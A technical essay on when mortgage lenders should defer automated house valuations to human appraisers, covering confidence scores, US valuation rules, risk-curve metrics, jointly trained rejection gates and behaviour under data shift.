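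A lender can also use the forecast standard deviation to estimate the probability that the house is worth less than the loan. If errors are normally distributed and the loan is 80% of the valuation, this probability is 6% when the standard deviation is 13%, and 16% when it is 20%. If the loan is only half of the valuation, the probability is below 1% even with a standard deviation of 20%. A lender could therefore reasonably accept a low-confidence valuation for a small loan and defer a medium-confidence one for a large loan.

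### The common confidence score and federal rules

Scores from different vendors remained hard to compare. Inside Mortgage Finance's *MISMO Launches Confidence Score Standard for AVMs* (2025) gives the example of three vendors that rate the same property "92", "B" and "High". On 21 August 2025, MISMO (2025), the standards organisation for US property finance, released a common confidence score from 0% to 100% that refers to accuracy within 10% of the market value. A MISMO vice president told Inside Mortgage Finance that lenders could use it instead of the forecast standard deviation, whose complexity had limited its use. In April 2026, MISMO (2026) gave the score "recommendation" status, the final step for its standards, after six organisations implemented it.

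If the score is the probability that a valuation is within 10% of the market value, a lender can convert it into a forecast standard deviation by assuming that the errors are normally distributed. Freddie Mac's old boundaries of 13% and 20% then correspond to scores of about 56% and 38%. The table applies the same conversion to the earlier cost example, in which the lender should defer when the standard deviation exceeds about $31,300.

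| Value of the house | Highest acceptable deviation | Lowest acceptable score |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 20.9% | 37% |
| $300,000 | 10.4% | 66% |
| $600,000 | 5.2% | 94% |

If the loss depends on the error in dollars, using one minimum score for all houses would send too many appraisers to cheap houses and too few to expensive ones.

The Appraisal Institute, the appraisers' professional body, is cautious about the standard. Its *MISMO’s AVM Confidence Score + Upcoming Rent Control Webinar* (2026) notes that a common score does not make any model more accurate, and that vendors' methods and data still differ. The Institute expects lenders to use the score to set clearer thresholds for ordering an appraisal, and advises appraisers to treat a low score as a reason to look more closely, not as proof that the value is wrong. A lender can check each vendor's scores by taking past valuations with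 scores near 80% and seeing whether about 80% of them were within 10% of the sale price.

The Federal Housing Finance Agency and five other agencies adopted a quality-control rule for valuation models that took effect on 1 October 2025. It requires lenders to test random samples and to have controls designed to ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates, prevent manipulation of data, avoid conflicts of interest and comply with nondiscrimination laws. The agencies let each lender design these controls to suit its size and risks, so the rule sets no minimum score or maximum error. They also declined to apply the rule directly to vendors, so a lender that buys its valuations remains responsible for the controls, though it can ask the vendor or an independent tester for help.

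The regulations that determine when a lender may lend without an appraisal may also change soon. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), an executive order of March 2026 directs banking regulators to expand alternative valuation models and reduce unnecessary appraisal requirements for low-risk transactions. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations give recommendations for improving home appraisal regulations* (2026) reports that in August three banking and housing-finance associations asked the regulators to raise the appraisal exemption for homes from $400,000 to $625,000. A higher exemption would let lenders rely on models for larger transactions, where the same percentage error costs more.

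Valuation models may also get a new use that needs a different threshold. National Law Review's *New Executive Order Targets Mortgage Insurance, Manufactured Housing, and Title Insurance* describes an order of 22 October 2026 that authorises a pilot at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored mortgage companies. They would use models to find borrowers whose homes are now worth enough for their mortgage insurance to end. An overvaluation could end the insurance too early, while an undervaluation could leave borrowers paying for insurance they no longer need. The companies would therefore have to weigh the two errors separately when setting the threshold.

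## Measuring whether deferral removes the large errors

A lender that defers by interval width needs to test its intervals on sales not used for training or calibration. The intervals should contain the right share of prices without being wider than necessary, and the houses with the largest errors should have the widest intervals. The lender needs to check both, because intervals can meet either requirement without meeting the other.

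Suppose the lender tests its model on ten houses. Ordered from the narrowest interval to the widest, the valuations have absolute errors of 2, 5, 1, 8, 4, 12, 3, 20, 9 and 30 thousand pounds.

### Coverage, width and the interval score

The first test starts from interval coverage and mean width. Suppose the ten intervals extend 6, 8, 9, 10, 12, 14, 18, 22, 26 and 28 on either side of the valuation. Only the last interval misses its price, by 2, so coverage is 90% and the mean width is 30.6.

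Neither figure is enough alone, because a very wide interval nearly always contains the price and a very narrow one rarely does. The interval score, also known as the Winkler score, combines them. For an interval meant to miss a share α of prices, it is

(U − L) + (2/α) · (distance by which the price falls outside the interval),

and lower is better. For 90% intervals the multiplier is 20, so the one miss adds a penalty of 40, or 4 when averaged over the ten houses. The mean interval score is 34.6.

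The interval score is 2/α times the sum of the pinball losses of the two bounds, so the correct quantiles give the lowest expected score.

Suppose the lender replaces these intervals with the valuation ± 20 for every house. Nine of the ten intervals still contain the price, so coverage is again 90%. These intervals pass the coverage test but are useless for deferral, because they all have the same width. Conversely, if the lender divides the original widths by ten, the ranking stays the same but no interval contains its price.

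The constant width has a worse interval score, at 60 instead of 34.6, but the interval score does not measure ranking either. A more accurate model with no error above 15 could use a constant width of 30 and score 30, which is better than 34.6, without ranking the outputs at all. The interval score also does not depend on the valuation, so it cannot detect errors in a deployed model that was trained separately.

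Rubi and Katz use the interval score to compare deferral rules because coverage and mean width no longer summarize performance fairly once a rule has selected some of the houses. A rule can lower the mean width of the accepted intervals by keeping narrow intervals that don't contain the true value.

### A risk curve by hand

For the second test, the lender accepts the houses one at a time, starting with the one that has the narrowest interval, and records the mean error of the accepted houses after each step. The last column gives the result for a perfect ranking, where the lender accepts the houses with the smallest errors first.

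| Houses accepted | Mean error, ranked by width | Mean error, perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 5.3 | 3.8 |
| 7 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| 8 | 6.9 | 5.5 |
| 9 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 9.4 | 9.4 |

Plotting either column against the acceptance rate gives a risk curve. If the lender accepts all ten houses, the mean error is 9.4. If it accepts the seven with the narrowest intervals, the mean is 5.0, compared with 4.57 for a perfect ranking. Deferring three houses at random would leave it at 9.4 on average. Width therefore closes

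(9.4 − 5.0) / (9.4 − 4.57) = 91%

of the gap between random deferral and a perfect ranking at this acceptance rate.

The curve for width is uneven. It falls from 3.5 to 2.7 when the third house has an error of 1. The left end of any risk curve depends on a few houses, so small dips there mean little.

The constant-width intervals give every house the same score, so a program has to break the ties to rank them. If it keeps the file's order and the file lists houses by size of error, the useless score will appear perfect. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of deferral in image classification, avoids this by using the expected risk when tied cases are ordered at random. The constant-width curve is then correctly flat at 9.4.

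### The area under the curve

To compare many methods, researchers often reduce the curve to one number. If R_k is the mean error of the first k houses in the ranking, the area under the risk curve for N houses is

(R_1 + R_2 + … + R_N) / N.

In the example, this area is 4.99 when ranking by interval width and 4.04 for a perfect ranking, so the excess area is 0.95. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), the area estimates the expected selective risk when the target acceptance rate is picked uniformly at random. Lenders don't choose their rates this way. A lender that can appraise at most 20% of its applications needs only the part of the curve from 80% to 100% acceptance, and the method with the smallest total area may not be the best in that range. *ShiftGuard* also reports the risk at acceptance rates of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%, which is more useful to a reader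 who can defer only a certain share of outputs.

The excess area depends on the model's accuracy as well as the quality of the ranking, which it was meant to isolate. If every error in the example doubled and the order stayed the same, the excess area would double to 1.9. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) describes a proposal to rescale the area according to where it falls between the values for a random ranking and a perfect one. On that scale, ranking by width in the example is 82% of the way from random to perfect, and doubling the errors doesn't change that figure.

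Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, make a more basic criticism, which rescaling does not answer. An error early in the ranking enters almost every R_k, and it has most influence where k is small. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives the exact weights. The error in position j contributes to the area in proportion to

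1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/N.

With ten houses, an error on the house ranked first counts 29 times as much as the same error on the house ranked last. With 1,000 houses, an error on the house ranked first counts about 11 times as much as the same error on a house in the middle of the ranking.

Traub and colleagues propose dividing the total error of the accepted cases by the number of all cases before averaging over acceptance rates. A case's weight then falls linearly with its confidence rank, so the most confident case counts only about twice as much as the one in the middle. They compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, and the three best scores changed on five of them under the new measure.

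In one example from CIFAR-10, the method with better accuracy and better ranking had the worse area under the ordinary curve. Four of its 446 mistakes, all among its most confident predictions, caused the peaks in the curve up to an acceptance rate of about 27%. The images behind these four mistakes were ambiguous or mislabeled. House data have similar problems, such as a sale price with a missing digit or a cheap sale between relatives. A few of these among the narrowest intervals could determine which method appears best.

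The changes in rank show that the choice of measure matters, but not that the new measure is right for every user. The new measure gives heavy weight to mistakes on the first few houses in the ranking. This suits a lender that accepts only the safest tenth of its valuations, but is hard to justify for one that accepts 80%.

*UtilityBench* (2026), which concerns language models, proves that no measure based only on the ranked order of right and wrong answers can reflect how serious each mistake is. Two systems can have identical risk curves although one accepts minor mistakes and the other accepts serious ones, and the system with the better area under the curve can be the less useful one. Measuring the size of the error instead only partly helps a lender, because an overvaluation of £30,000 matters more when the loan is close to the value of the house. A lender that can estimate its loss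 in money should plot that loss.

### AUROC for errors above a tolerance

The lender can also choose a tolerance and calculate the AUROC of interval width for detecting errors above it. With a tolerance of 10, the bad valuations are the ones with errors of 12, 20 and 30. Of the seven good valuations, five have narrower intervals than the valuation with an error of 12, six than the one with an error of 20, and all seven than the one with an error of 30. The bad valuation therefore has the wider interval in 18 of the 21 possible pairs of a bad and a good valuation, so the AUROC is 0.86.

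The AUROC depends on the tolerance. It is 0.75 for a tolerance of 4 and 1.0 for a tolerance of 25. It doesn't measure how far an error exceeds the tolerance, so it would still be 0.86 if the error of 30 were 300.

Nor does the AUROC indicate how many bad valuations the lender will accept. Traub and colleagues show how it combines with the share b of valuations that are bad. Averaged over all acceptance rates, the share of houses that the lender accepts with a bad valuation is

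(1 − AUROC) · b · (1 − b) + b²/2.

This is 2.3% with b = 10% and an AUROC of 0.8, and 3.6% with b = 20% and an AUROC of 0.9. The second system ranks its errors better but lets more bad valuations through, because its model makes more of them.

### Why correct widths rank errors imperfectly

A wide interval means a large error is possible, but many houses with wide intervals have small errors. This limits the score on every measure of ranking, even if the lender knows the exact distribution of each error.

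Take two houses whose errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. Write the errors as Z₁ and 2Z₂, where Z₁ and Z₂ are standard normal. The second error is larger when |Z₁| < 2|Z₂|. The point (Z₁, Z₂) is equally likely to lie in any direction from zero, so the probability is the share of directions that satisfy this condition:

(2/π) · arctan 2 = 0.705.

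The house with twice the standard deviation therefore has the larger error only about 70% of the time. If its standard deviation is 1.2 times as large, the figure is 56%.

The ceiling also applies to risk curves. Suppose errors have a standard deviation of 10 for half of all houses and 20 for the other half, and the lender knows which houses are which. The mean absolute error is 12.0 for all houses and 8.0 for the more predictable half. A perfect ranking would accept the half with the smallest actual errors, whose mean is 4.4. At this acceptance rate, even the best ranking based on the standard deviations closes only 53% of the gap between 12.0 and 4.4, and its AUROC for errors above 20 is only 0.73. The 91% in the ten-house example is higher than most real rankings could reach.

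Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain of uncertainties?*, measured how high Spearman's rank correlation gets when the uncertainties are correct. This correlation compares the order of the uncertainties with the order of the absolute errors. They drew ten errors from normal distributions with known and increasing standard deviations, and the correlation was 0.56. With standard deviations between 0.5 and 1.5, a more realistic range for chemical data, it was 0.31.

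*Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) reports observed correlations in a similar range, from 0.26 to 0.64, between predicted uncertainty and squared error. We cannot tell which of these are good without knowing how widely the predicted uncertainties vary.

Rasmussen and colleagues therefore calculate a reference value for each dataset. They draw simulated errors from the predicted standard deviations, compute the correlation, and repeat this about 1,000 times. For a random forest trained on 150,000 molecules, the observed correlation was 0.14 and the reference was 0.21. The uncertainties were flawed, but much less so than comparing 0.14 with 1 would suggest. When they sorted the test molecules by predicted uncertainty into groups of 250, the typical error in the most uncertain group was nearly twice that in the least uncertain group.

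The reference is calculated as if the predicted standard deviations were correct, so it can understate the ceiling when they are not. One neural network had an observed correlation of 0.23, above its reference of 0.13, because its predicted uncertainties covered too narrow a range. After Rasmussen and colleagues refitted the uncertainties, the reference rose to 0.24 and the observed correlation stayed at 0.23.

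*Confidence curves for UQ validation* (Pernot, 2022), a draft marked as work in progress, applies the same idea to risk curves. It compares the observed curve with a reference, which is the average curve for errors simulated from the predicted standard deviations, with a band for chance variation. Pernot recommends the root mean squared error because its reference curve does not depend on the assumed shape of the error distribution. In one materials dataset, a random forest's standard deviations were about 1.4 times too large, and the observed curve lay below the reference. Calibration brought the observed curve close to the reference but no closer to the curve for a perfect ranking.

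Pernot advises against using a perfect ranking as a reference for standard deviations at all, and *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* (2023) extends this advice to intervals. The advice seems too strict for comparing two rankings of the same model's errors, because a perfect ranking provides a common scale. But a perfect ranking is a poor target, and a large gap from it does not by itself show that a better score exists.

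### Checks to demand

A reviewer of a deferral system should ask for the following:

- A comparison with random deferral at the same acceptance rate. There are 120 ways to defer three of the ten houses, and only two of them lower the mean error to 5.0 or less, so the result for width is unlikely to be luck.
- One fixed predictor whenever someone compares rankings. If each deferral score comes with its own valuation model, the lower curve may simply belong to the more accurate model. Rubi and Katz hold the predictor fixed when they compare interval width with a gate trained alongside the model.
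- Thresholds set on data other than the test set, with the acceptance rate that resulted. Rubi and Katz set thresholds on validation data for every method, but these transferred poorly to their bone-age test set of 200 images, so they treat those results as illustrative.
- Tail errors as well as means. Deferring the houses with errors of 9, 12 and 20 would lower the mean from 9.4 to 7.6 and still leave the error of 30 among the accepted valuations. The report should give a high percentile of the accepted errors and the share above a tolerance, with overvaluations counted separately.
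- The error and the acceptance rate for each important subgroup. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a medical grading task in which about 70% of the test cases belong to one grade. A system could defer every case from the rarer grades and report high accuracy on the rest.
- Confidence intervals for the curve and for differences between methods.

The bootstrap is the usual way to get confidence intervals. The lender draws a new test set of the same size from the old one, with replacement, rebuilds the risk curves of both methods, and records the difference between them. After several hundred repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences forms the interval. Using the same resampled houses for both methods matters because a few very hard houses raise both curves.

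Traub and colleagues ran a significance test across 500 resamples. That test treats resamples of one dataset much like new observations, so even a tiny difference can become significant with enough resamples. An interval for the size of the difference is easier to interpret.

Small test sets are a particular problem at low acceptance rates. One of Rubi and Katz's datasets has only nine accepted test cases at a 30% rate, and they added eight larger datasets for this reason. Resampling the test set also doesn't capture the variation that comes from training. In the medical-charges data that Shah and colleagues used, the area under the risk curve for one standard network averaged 0.037 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.026, so a single run would be very weak evidence of how well that network defers.

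These checks cover only houses like those in the test set, so they would not reveal the kind of failure Lawal and colleagues found in tree-based intervals beyond the range of the training data.

### Groups whose error rises as the lender defers more

The medical-charges data also show why subgroups need separate curves. Deferral lowered the error for women but raised it for men. Men made up only about a third of the sample, so an overall curve would mostly have reflected the women.

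Shah and colleagues' artificial example makes the cause clear. The outcome depends on two features, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. For the majority, 90% of cases, the noise variance is 0.1x₁ + 0.15x₂. For the minority it is 0.1x₁ + 0.15(1 − x₂), so the effect of x₂ is reversed. A model that does not know the group can at best learn the average variance,

0.1x₁ + 0.12x₂ + 0.015.

The deferral score rises with x₂, so the rule defers minority cases with a high x₂, which are the most predictable in that group, and keeps those with a low x₂. When the rule ranks by x₁ alone, error falls for both groups as the system defers more, though overall error is slightly higher.

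Shah and colleagues propose a criterion called monotonic selective risk, which requires that no group's mean squared error rise when the system becomes stricter about what it accepts. They prove that this holds if the model works from a representation of the input, Φ(x), such that among cases with the same Φ(x), the outcome has the same mean and variance in every group. The model must also predict that mean and defer by that variance.

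Under these conditions, a case's expected squared error equals its variance score, whichever group it belongs to. A stricter threshold removes the highest-scoring cases from each group, so the average of the remaining scores cannot rise.

They turn this into two training methods, both of which require each person's group during training but not afterwards. The first trains one network to predict a mean and a variance, and adds a penalty when knowing the group would still improve predictions of the outcome from Φ(x). The second trains separate networks for the mean and the squared residuals. For each quantity, it penalises differences in accuracy between group-specific models and models for a randomly chosen group, which pushes Φ(x) towards making them equally accurate.

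The table gives the area under the curve of mean squared error for the minority group and for everyone, averaged over five runs. In the data on violent crime in US communities, the minority group consists of communities where at least 20% of residents are black.

| Data and method | Minority: standard training | Minority: with penalty | Everyone: standard training | Everyone: with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
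| Medical charges, first method | 0.0442 | 0.0167 | 0.0371 | 0.0195 |
| Medical charges, second method | 0.0175 | 0.0120 | 0.0142 | 0.0099 |
| Crime, first method | 0.0345 | 0.0296 | 0.0075 | 0.0079 |
| Crime, second method | 0.0442 | 0.0375 | 0.0101 | 0.0117 |

The minority result improved in all four comparisons. In the crime data, the overall result became slightly worse, a trade-off we would expect from the artificial example. The evidence is still thin because the test set for medical charges contained about 200 people, probably fewer than 70 of them men, and part of the largest improvement may come from the unstable network used as its baseline.

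The second method's baseline failed more completely on the medical charges, where error rose for both groups as it deferred more. This may be because it learned the variance from residuals on its own training data. Comparing it with random deferral would have been enough to reject it.

The criterion can be met even if one group's error stays far above another's, or if the system defers nearly everyone in one group, as long as each curve moves in the right direction. A lender should therefore also check how large each group's error is and what its acceptance rate is. If the groups are property types, such as terraced houses and villas, the lender knows the group when it values the house and can estimate the error separately for each type. Shah and colleagues' methods are more relevant when the group is a personal characteristic that the lender cannot use, or does not know, at the time of the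 decision.

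## Training the deferral decision together with the model

A lender that trains its own valuation model can train the deferral decision along with it. The model has an extra output, called a gate, which determines whether to accept the valuation for each house, and errors on accepted houses count most in the loss. A threshold on interval width or predicted error, by contrast, is applied to a model that was trained to value every house well.

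### SelectiveNet

In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) introduced the best-known design of this kind for neural networks. They argue that a network should not use capacity on cases it will never answer. They compare this to an exam with ten topics in which each student answers only five questions, so a student can prepare just the five easiest topics.

The network has a shared body of layers and three outputs:

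- The predictor f(x) gives the valuation.
- The gate g(x) gives a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means "accept".
- The auxiliary output h(x) also gives a valuation, but the developer discards it after training.

For n training houses, write gᵢ for the gate's value on house i and ℓᵢ for the predictor's loss there, such as the squared error. Then

selective risk R = (g₁ℓ₁ + … + gₙℓₙ) / (g₁ + … + gₙ),

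acceptance rate A = (g₁ + … + gₙ) / n,

training loss = ½ · [R + 32 · max(0, c − A)²] + ½ · (average loss of h on all n houses).

Here c is the target acceptance rate. The bracket contains the average error, weighted by the gate, and a penalty for accepting too few houses. Without the penalty, the gate could lower R by accepting only the easiest house.

Suppose four houses have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0, with prices scaled to have a variance of 1, and the gate gives them values of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. The selective risk is 0.91/2.8 = 0.325, half the plain average of 0.65. The acceptance rate is 70%, so there is no penalty if the target is also 70%. If the target is 80%, the penalty is 32 × 0.1² = 0.32, which cancels almost the whole gain. The weight of 32 suits scaled prices but would be far too small if the squared errors were calculated from prices in pounds.

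The derivative of the selective risk R with respect to one gate value gᵢ is (ℓᵢ − R)/(g₁ + … + gₙ). Apart from the effect of the penalty, training therefore opens the gate for houses whose loss ℓᵢ is below the current selective risk and closes it for houses whose loss is above it. In the example, it opens the gate for the first three houses and closes it for the fourth.

The gate also controls how much the predictor learns from each house. The fourth house has less than a quarter of the first one's weight, so the predictor does little to reduce its large error, and the gate keeps rejecting it. Early in training, this can happen to houses that the network would have learned to value accurately. The auxiliary output counteracts this because it is trained on all houses equally, which keeps the shared layers useful for the rejected ones. Geifman and El-Yaniv report that without the auxiliary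 output, the network tends to overfit to the wrong subset of the training data.

During training, SelectiveNet's gate only gives each house a weight. The developer turns these weights into yes-or-no decisions afterwards by applying a threshold. On CIFAR-10, a target of 70% acceptance led to 77% at the default threshold of 0.5, so Geifman and El-Yaniv reset the threshold using unlabelled images. *Gumbel-Softmax Selective Networks* (2022) describes a variant that makes yes-or-no decisions during training, for both regression and classification.

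The SelectiveNet paper includes one regression test, on 1,030 samples of concrete. It compares SelectiveNet with Monte Carlo dropout, which makes 200 predictions for each case with random parts of the network switched off and defers the cases where the predictions vary most. At 80% acceptance, the mean squared error was 30.5 for SelectiveNet and 35.5 for dropout. At 50% acceptance, the errors were 26.8 and 28.9. SelectiveNet's error was 7% to 17% lower than dropout's at acceptance rates of 80% and below. The paper reports this advantage as 27% to 30%, but those figures are SelectiveNet's errors.

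A better result from joint training does not show that the gate ranks cases well. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) supports an earlier finding that SelectiveNet image classifiers defer better when the developer ignores the gate and uses the top class score instead. The gate may still have improved the network during training. To test the gate, we need to compare it with another score from the same trained model.

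### An interval, a point estimate and two gates

Rubi and Katz make this comparison for regression in their preprint. Their network returns a lower bound L(x), an upper bound U(x) and a number v(x) between 0 and 1 that places the point estimate inside the interval:

f(x) = v(x) · U(x) + (1 − v(x)) · L(x).

With bounds of £180,000 and £240,000 and v = 0.25, the valuation is £195,000. If the house sells for £250,000, the price is outside the interval. If it sells for £235,000, the price is inside the interval, but the valuation is £40,000 too low. Rubi and Katz train a separate gate for each kind of failure.

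The interval gate weights a version of the quality-driven loss, which favors narrow intervals with a given coverage, and SelectiveNet's penalty for accepting too few houses is added. The gate lowers the weighted loss by closing for houses whose intervals miss the true value. The value gate weights the squared error of the point estimate. The system accepts a house only if both gates accept it, but a full set of auxiliary outputs is trained on every house.

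Each gate has its own acceptance target. If each accepts 85% of houses, together they reject at most 15% + 15% = 30%, so the system accepts at least 70%. Rubi and Katz add a penalty for falling below this minimum. The penalty does not make the gates reject the same houses, because two gates that reject entirely different houses still meet the minimum.

*Selective prediction-set models with coverage rate guarantees* had already proposed models that either return a set of plausible outcomes or abstain. Rubi and Katz's contribution is to combine the interval with a point estimate and an acceptance target.

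They tested the method with 95% intervals on 18 tabular datasets of 308 to 581,835 rows and on two image tasks, estimating bone age from X-rays and a person's age from face photographs. The table shows how often accepted intervals missed the true value at about 70% acceptance, and the interval score, which is the interval's width plus a penalty for misses. Both rules use the same trained model.

| Dataset | Misses, gates | Misses, width threshold | Interval score, gates | Interval score, width threshold |
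|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamonds | 2.7% | 11.0% | 0.26 | 2.28 |
| New York taxis | 4.2% | 11.3% | 2.98 | 7.20 |
| Wine quality | 18.8% | 29.9% | 5.39 | 9.29 |
| Concrete strength | 15.0% | 19.1% | 1.66 | 2.03 |
| Power plant | 6.3% | 7.6% | 1.14 | 1.20 |
| Median of all 18 | 5.4% | 11.3% | 1.40 | 2.25 |

The gates had the better interval score on all 18 datasets, although the intervals they accepted were typically 9% wider.

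### Why a width threshold keeps the misses

In these models, wide intervals miss the true value less often than narrow ones, so a rule that defers wide intervals defers many correct ones and keeps the narrow ones that miss. This is why width had an AUROC of only 0.38 for detecting misses, while the interval gate reached 0.79.

When a 95% interval misses the price, the interval score is the interval's width plus 40 times the distance from the price to the nearest end of the interval. An interval 20 wide that misses by 5 scores 20 + 200 = 220, while one 100 wide that contains the price scores 100. The width threshold would accept the narrow interval first, even though its score is worse.

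This matters to a lender that uses the interval, for example by limiting the loan to a share of the lower bound. Suppose the interval is 195 to 205 and the house sells for 170. The lender treated 195 as a cautious estimate of the price, and a width threshold makes such cases a larger share of the accepted loans. Rubi and Katz's radiologist has the same problem if she uses the interval to judge whether a child's skeletal age fits their actual age.

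A narrow interval that misses the price matters much less to a lender that uses only the valuation, because the valuation can still be close to the price. Interval width predicts large point errors reasonably well, with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.63 and 0.65 for the two gates. However, Rubi and Katz count a point error as large only if the interval contains the price and the error is above the median for such cases. They count a badly wrong valuation with a narrow interval as a miss instead, but a lender that uses only the valuation still wants to catch it. This probably explains why a learned gate also beat width on root mean squared error. In a version with a single gate, the gate closed a median of 59% of the gap between the width threshold and a perfect ranking on that measure, compared with 87% on the interval score.

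Comparing the gate with a width threshold on the same model may make the gate look better than it is. Training gives little weight to the intervals of houses that the gate rejects, so those intervals can be narrow and wrong while adding almost nothing to the loss. The width threshold still ranks houses by these intervals, which may also contribute to the AUROC of 0.38.

A lender choosing between the methods would compare the gated model with an ordinary interval model that has its own width threshold. Rubi and Katz make this comparison for point errors. At 70% acceptance, the single-gate model had the lower error on 14 of the 18 tabular datasets, but the median improvement was only about 4%. At the extremes, it reduced the error by 40% on video transcoding times and more than doubled it on the naval data, where errors are already tiny.

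### Where joint training helped less

The two-gate model failed most clearly on the largest image task, which had about 172,000 photographs of faces. SelectiveNet's mean error at 70% acceptance was 6.3 years. The typical two-gate model had an error of 8.2 years at 70% to 80% acceptance, worse than the 7.7 years of an ordinary interval model that answered every case. Rubi and Katz report a smaller gap in their main text, but that figure uses the best of their search trials, and they call the median trial the fair comparison. SelectiveNet also started from a more accurate network, with an error of about 7.3 years on all photographs, so its gate accounts for only part of the difference.

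On the tabular data at 70% acceptance, the two-gate model had a lower error than SelectiveNet on 14 of 18 datasets and tied on two. The two models' networks differed here too. On the yacht data, SelectiveNet's error with no deferral was almost four times that of the ordinary interval model, so a large part of the two-gate model's advantage there did not come from its gates.

Gains were small where the noise was nearly constant. If all houses are about equally hard to value, no rule can reduce error much by choosing which ones to defer. The single gate closed 95% of the gap in point error between ranking by interval width and a perfect ranking on the diamonds data, but 16% on the power-plant data and less than 1% on the faces data. Across the 20 datasets, the share of the gap closed had a rank correlation of 0.54 with a measure of how unevenly errors were spread, which is suggestive but rests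 on few datasets.

When Rubi and Katz froze a finished interval model and trained only the gate, the error at 50% acceptance was a median of 5.6% higher than with joint training, and it was higher on 15 of 18 datasets. Removing the auxiliary outputs raised the error by 2.0%. A good error model added afterwards may still match joint training, because their baselines did not include one trained on held-out residuals.

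The gates also have no finite-sample guarantee. On the wine data, 18.8% of the accepted intervals missed the true value, against a target of 5%. The lender can fix this by calibrating on held-out sales that the gates accept, which Rubi and Katz leave to future work. But the lender can do the same with a width threshold. Calibration would widen the accepted intervals until about 5% missed, and the gates' advantage in interval score might then be much smaller.

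### Ensemble disagreement and conformalized selective regression

Rubi and Katz also trained ensembles of five interval models and deferred the cases where the members disagreed most. Disagreement between the point estimates predicted misses with an AUROC of 0.58, better than width but well below the interval gate. On point error, it did worse than the ensemble's interval width on 18 of 20 datasets. This is plausible because disagreement leaves out noise, which the bootstrap score of Pugnana and colleagues includes.

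Disagreement was more useful in unusual regions. For each dataset, Rubi and Katz looked at the 20% of cases with the highest values of the feature most closely related to the error. Among these cases, the deferral rate rose by a median of 19 percentage points with the gate, 13 to 17 with disagreement and 5 with width. They chose these regions knowing where the errors were, so this is weak evidence about how any of the methods would handle new kinds of cases.

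In *Conformalized Selective Regression*, Sokol, Moniz and Chawla (2024) use a simpler rule that defers a prediction when its calibrated interval is wider than a threshold. They calibrate with conformalized quantile regression, which they present as a way to account for a model's own biases. But this calibration adds the same amount to every interval's width, so at a given acceptance rate the rule defers the same cases as it would with uncalibrated widths.

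Sokol and colleagues compared this rule with the fairness method of Shah and colleagues and the nearest-neighbour variance rule of Denis and colleagues, keeping the predictions fixed. The rule performed best on 20 of 25 additional datasets. On the insurance data with a quantile network, its normalised squared error at 80% acceptance was 0.29, compared with 0.38 for the fairness method and 0.30 for the variance rule. With boosted trees on the crime data, however, the fairness method had the lower error at all four acceptance rates they report.

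Sokol and colleagues measured only point error. Rubi and Katz also found interval width useful on that measure, so the two papers do not conflict. Sokol and colleagues did not test whether the accepted intervals contained the true values, or compare their rule with a jointly trained gate.

### Choosing between a threshold and a gate

A lender that buys its valuations has to use a threshold on a reported or estimated error. A lender with its own model should usually start with a threshold too, because thresholds work with boosted trees, which are often hard to beat on tabular data, while these gates need a neural network. If the network values houses less accurately than the trees do, a 4% gain from joint training may not offset that loss of accuracy.

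Training one gated model took a median of 1.6 times as long as training an ordinary interval model on nine of the smaller datasets. Rubi and Katz train a new model for each acceptance rate, so a curve with ten rates takes about 16 times as long as training one ordinary model. The lender can move the threshold a little without retraining. When Geifman and El-Yaniv trained a CIFAR-10 model for 80% acceptance and used it at 90%, its error was 2.40%, about the same as the 2.43% of a model trained for 90%. A model trained for 90% did worse at 70%, with an error of 0.51% compared with 0.32% for a model trained for 70%. In use, the gated network needs one pass per house, compared with five for a five-model ensemble.

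The gate is also a model and can be wrong. Fang and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction*, warn that a poorly fitted gate can undermine the deferral system. They use conformal prediction to show when the deferral decision is uncertain. A lender could also send the houses with uncertain decisions to an appraiser.

Retraining with a gate is most promising if the lender relies on the intervals, already uses a neural network, has many sales with uneven noise, and expects its appraisal budget to stay roughly fixed. Before adopting the gate, the lender should compare the gated model with its best existing model combined with a width threshold, calibrating each on the sales that model accepts.

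## Deferral when the data change after deployment

A lender derives its intervals, error model and threshold from past sales. New applications can involve different kinds of house, or the same kinds of house can start to sell for different prices.

Suppose 90% intervals cover 92% of terraced houses and 72% of villas, and villas make up 10% of past sales. Average coverage is then 90%. If villas become 40% of applications, average coverage falls to 84%, even though nothing about either type of house has changed. Statisticians call this kind of change in the mix of inputs covariate shift. Calibrating the intervals separately for each type would have prevented the drop. Angelopoulos and colleagues note more generally that intervals with 90% coverage at every input would keep that coverage however the mix of inputs changed.

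The table compares this case with two harder ones.

| Change | Interval width | Error model | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| More villas, a familiar type | As reliable for each house as before | As reliable for each house as before | Wrong on average, but the lender can reweight past sales |
| Flats in a district without past sales | Depends on how the model extrapolates | Depends on how the error model extrapolates | Past scores contain no information about the district |
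| All prices fall by 20% | Unchanged, because the records are unchanged | Unchanged, for the same reason | Past scores are too small, and only new prices reveal it |

### Why unfamiliar inputs can look reliable

If the last split on floor area in a tree is at 180 square metres, a house of 400 square metres falls in the same leaf as one of 190. It gets the same valuation and the same interval, so the interval's width doesn't show that the larger house's valuation may be less reliable.

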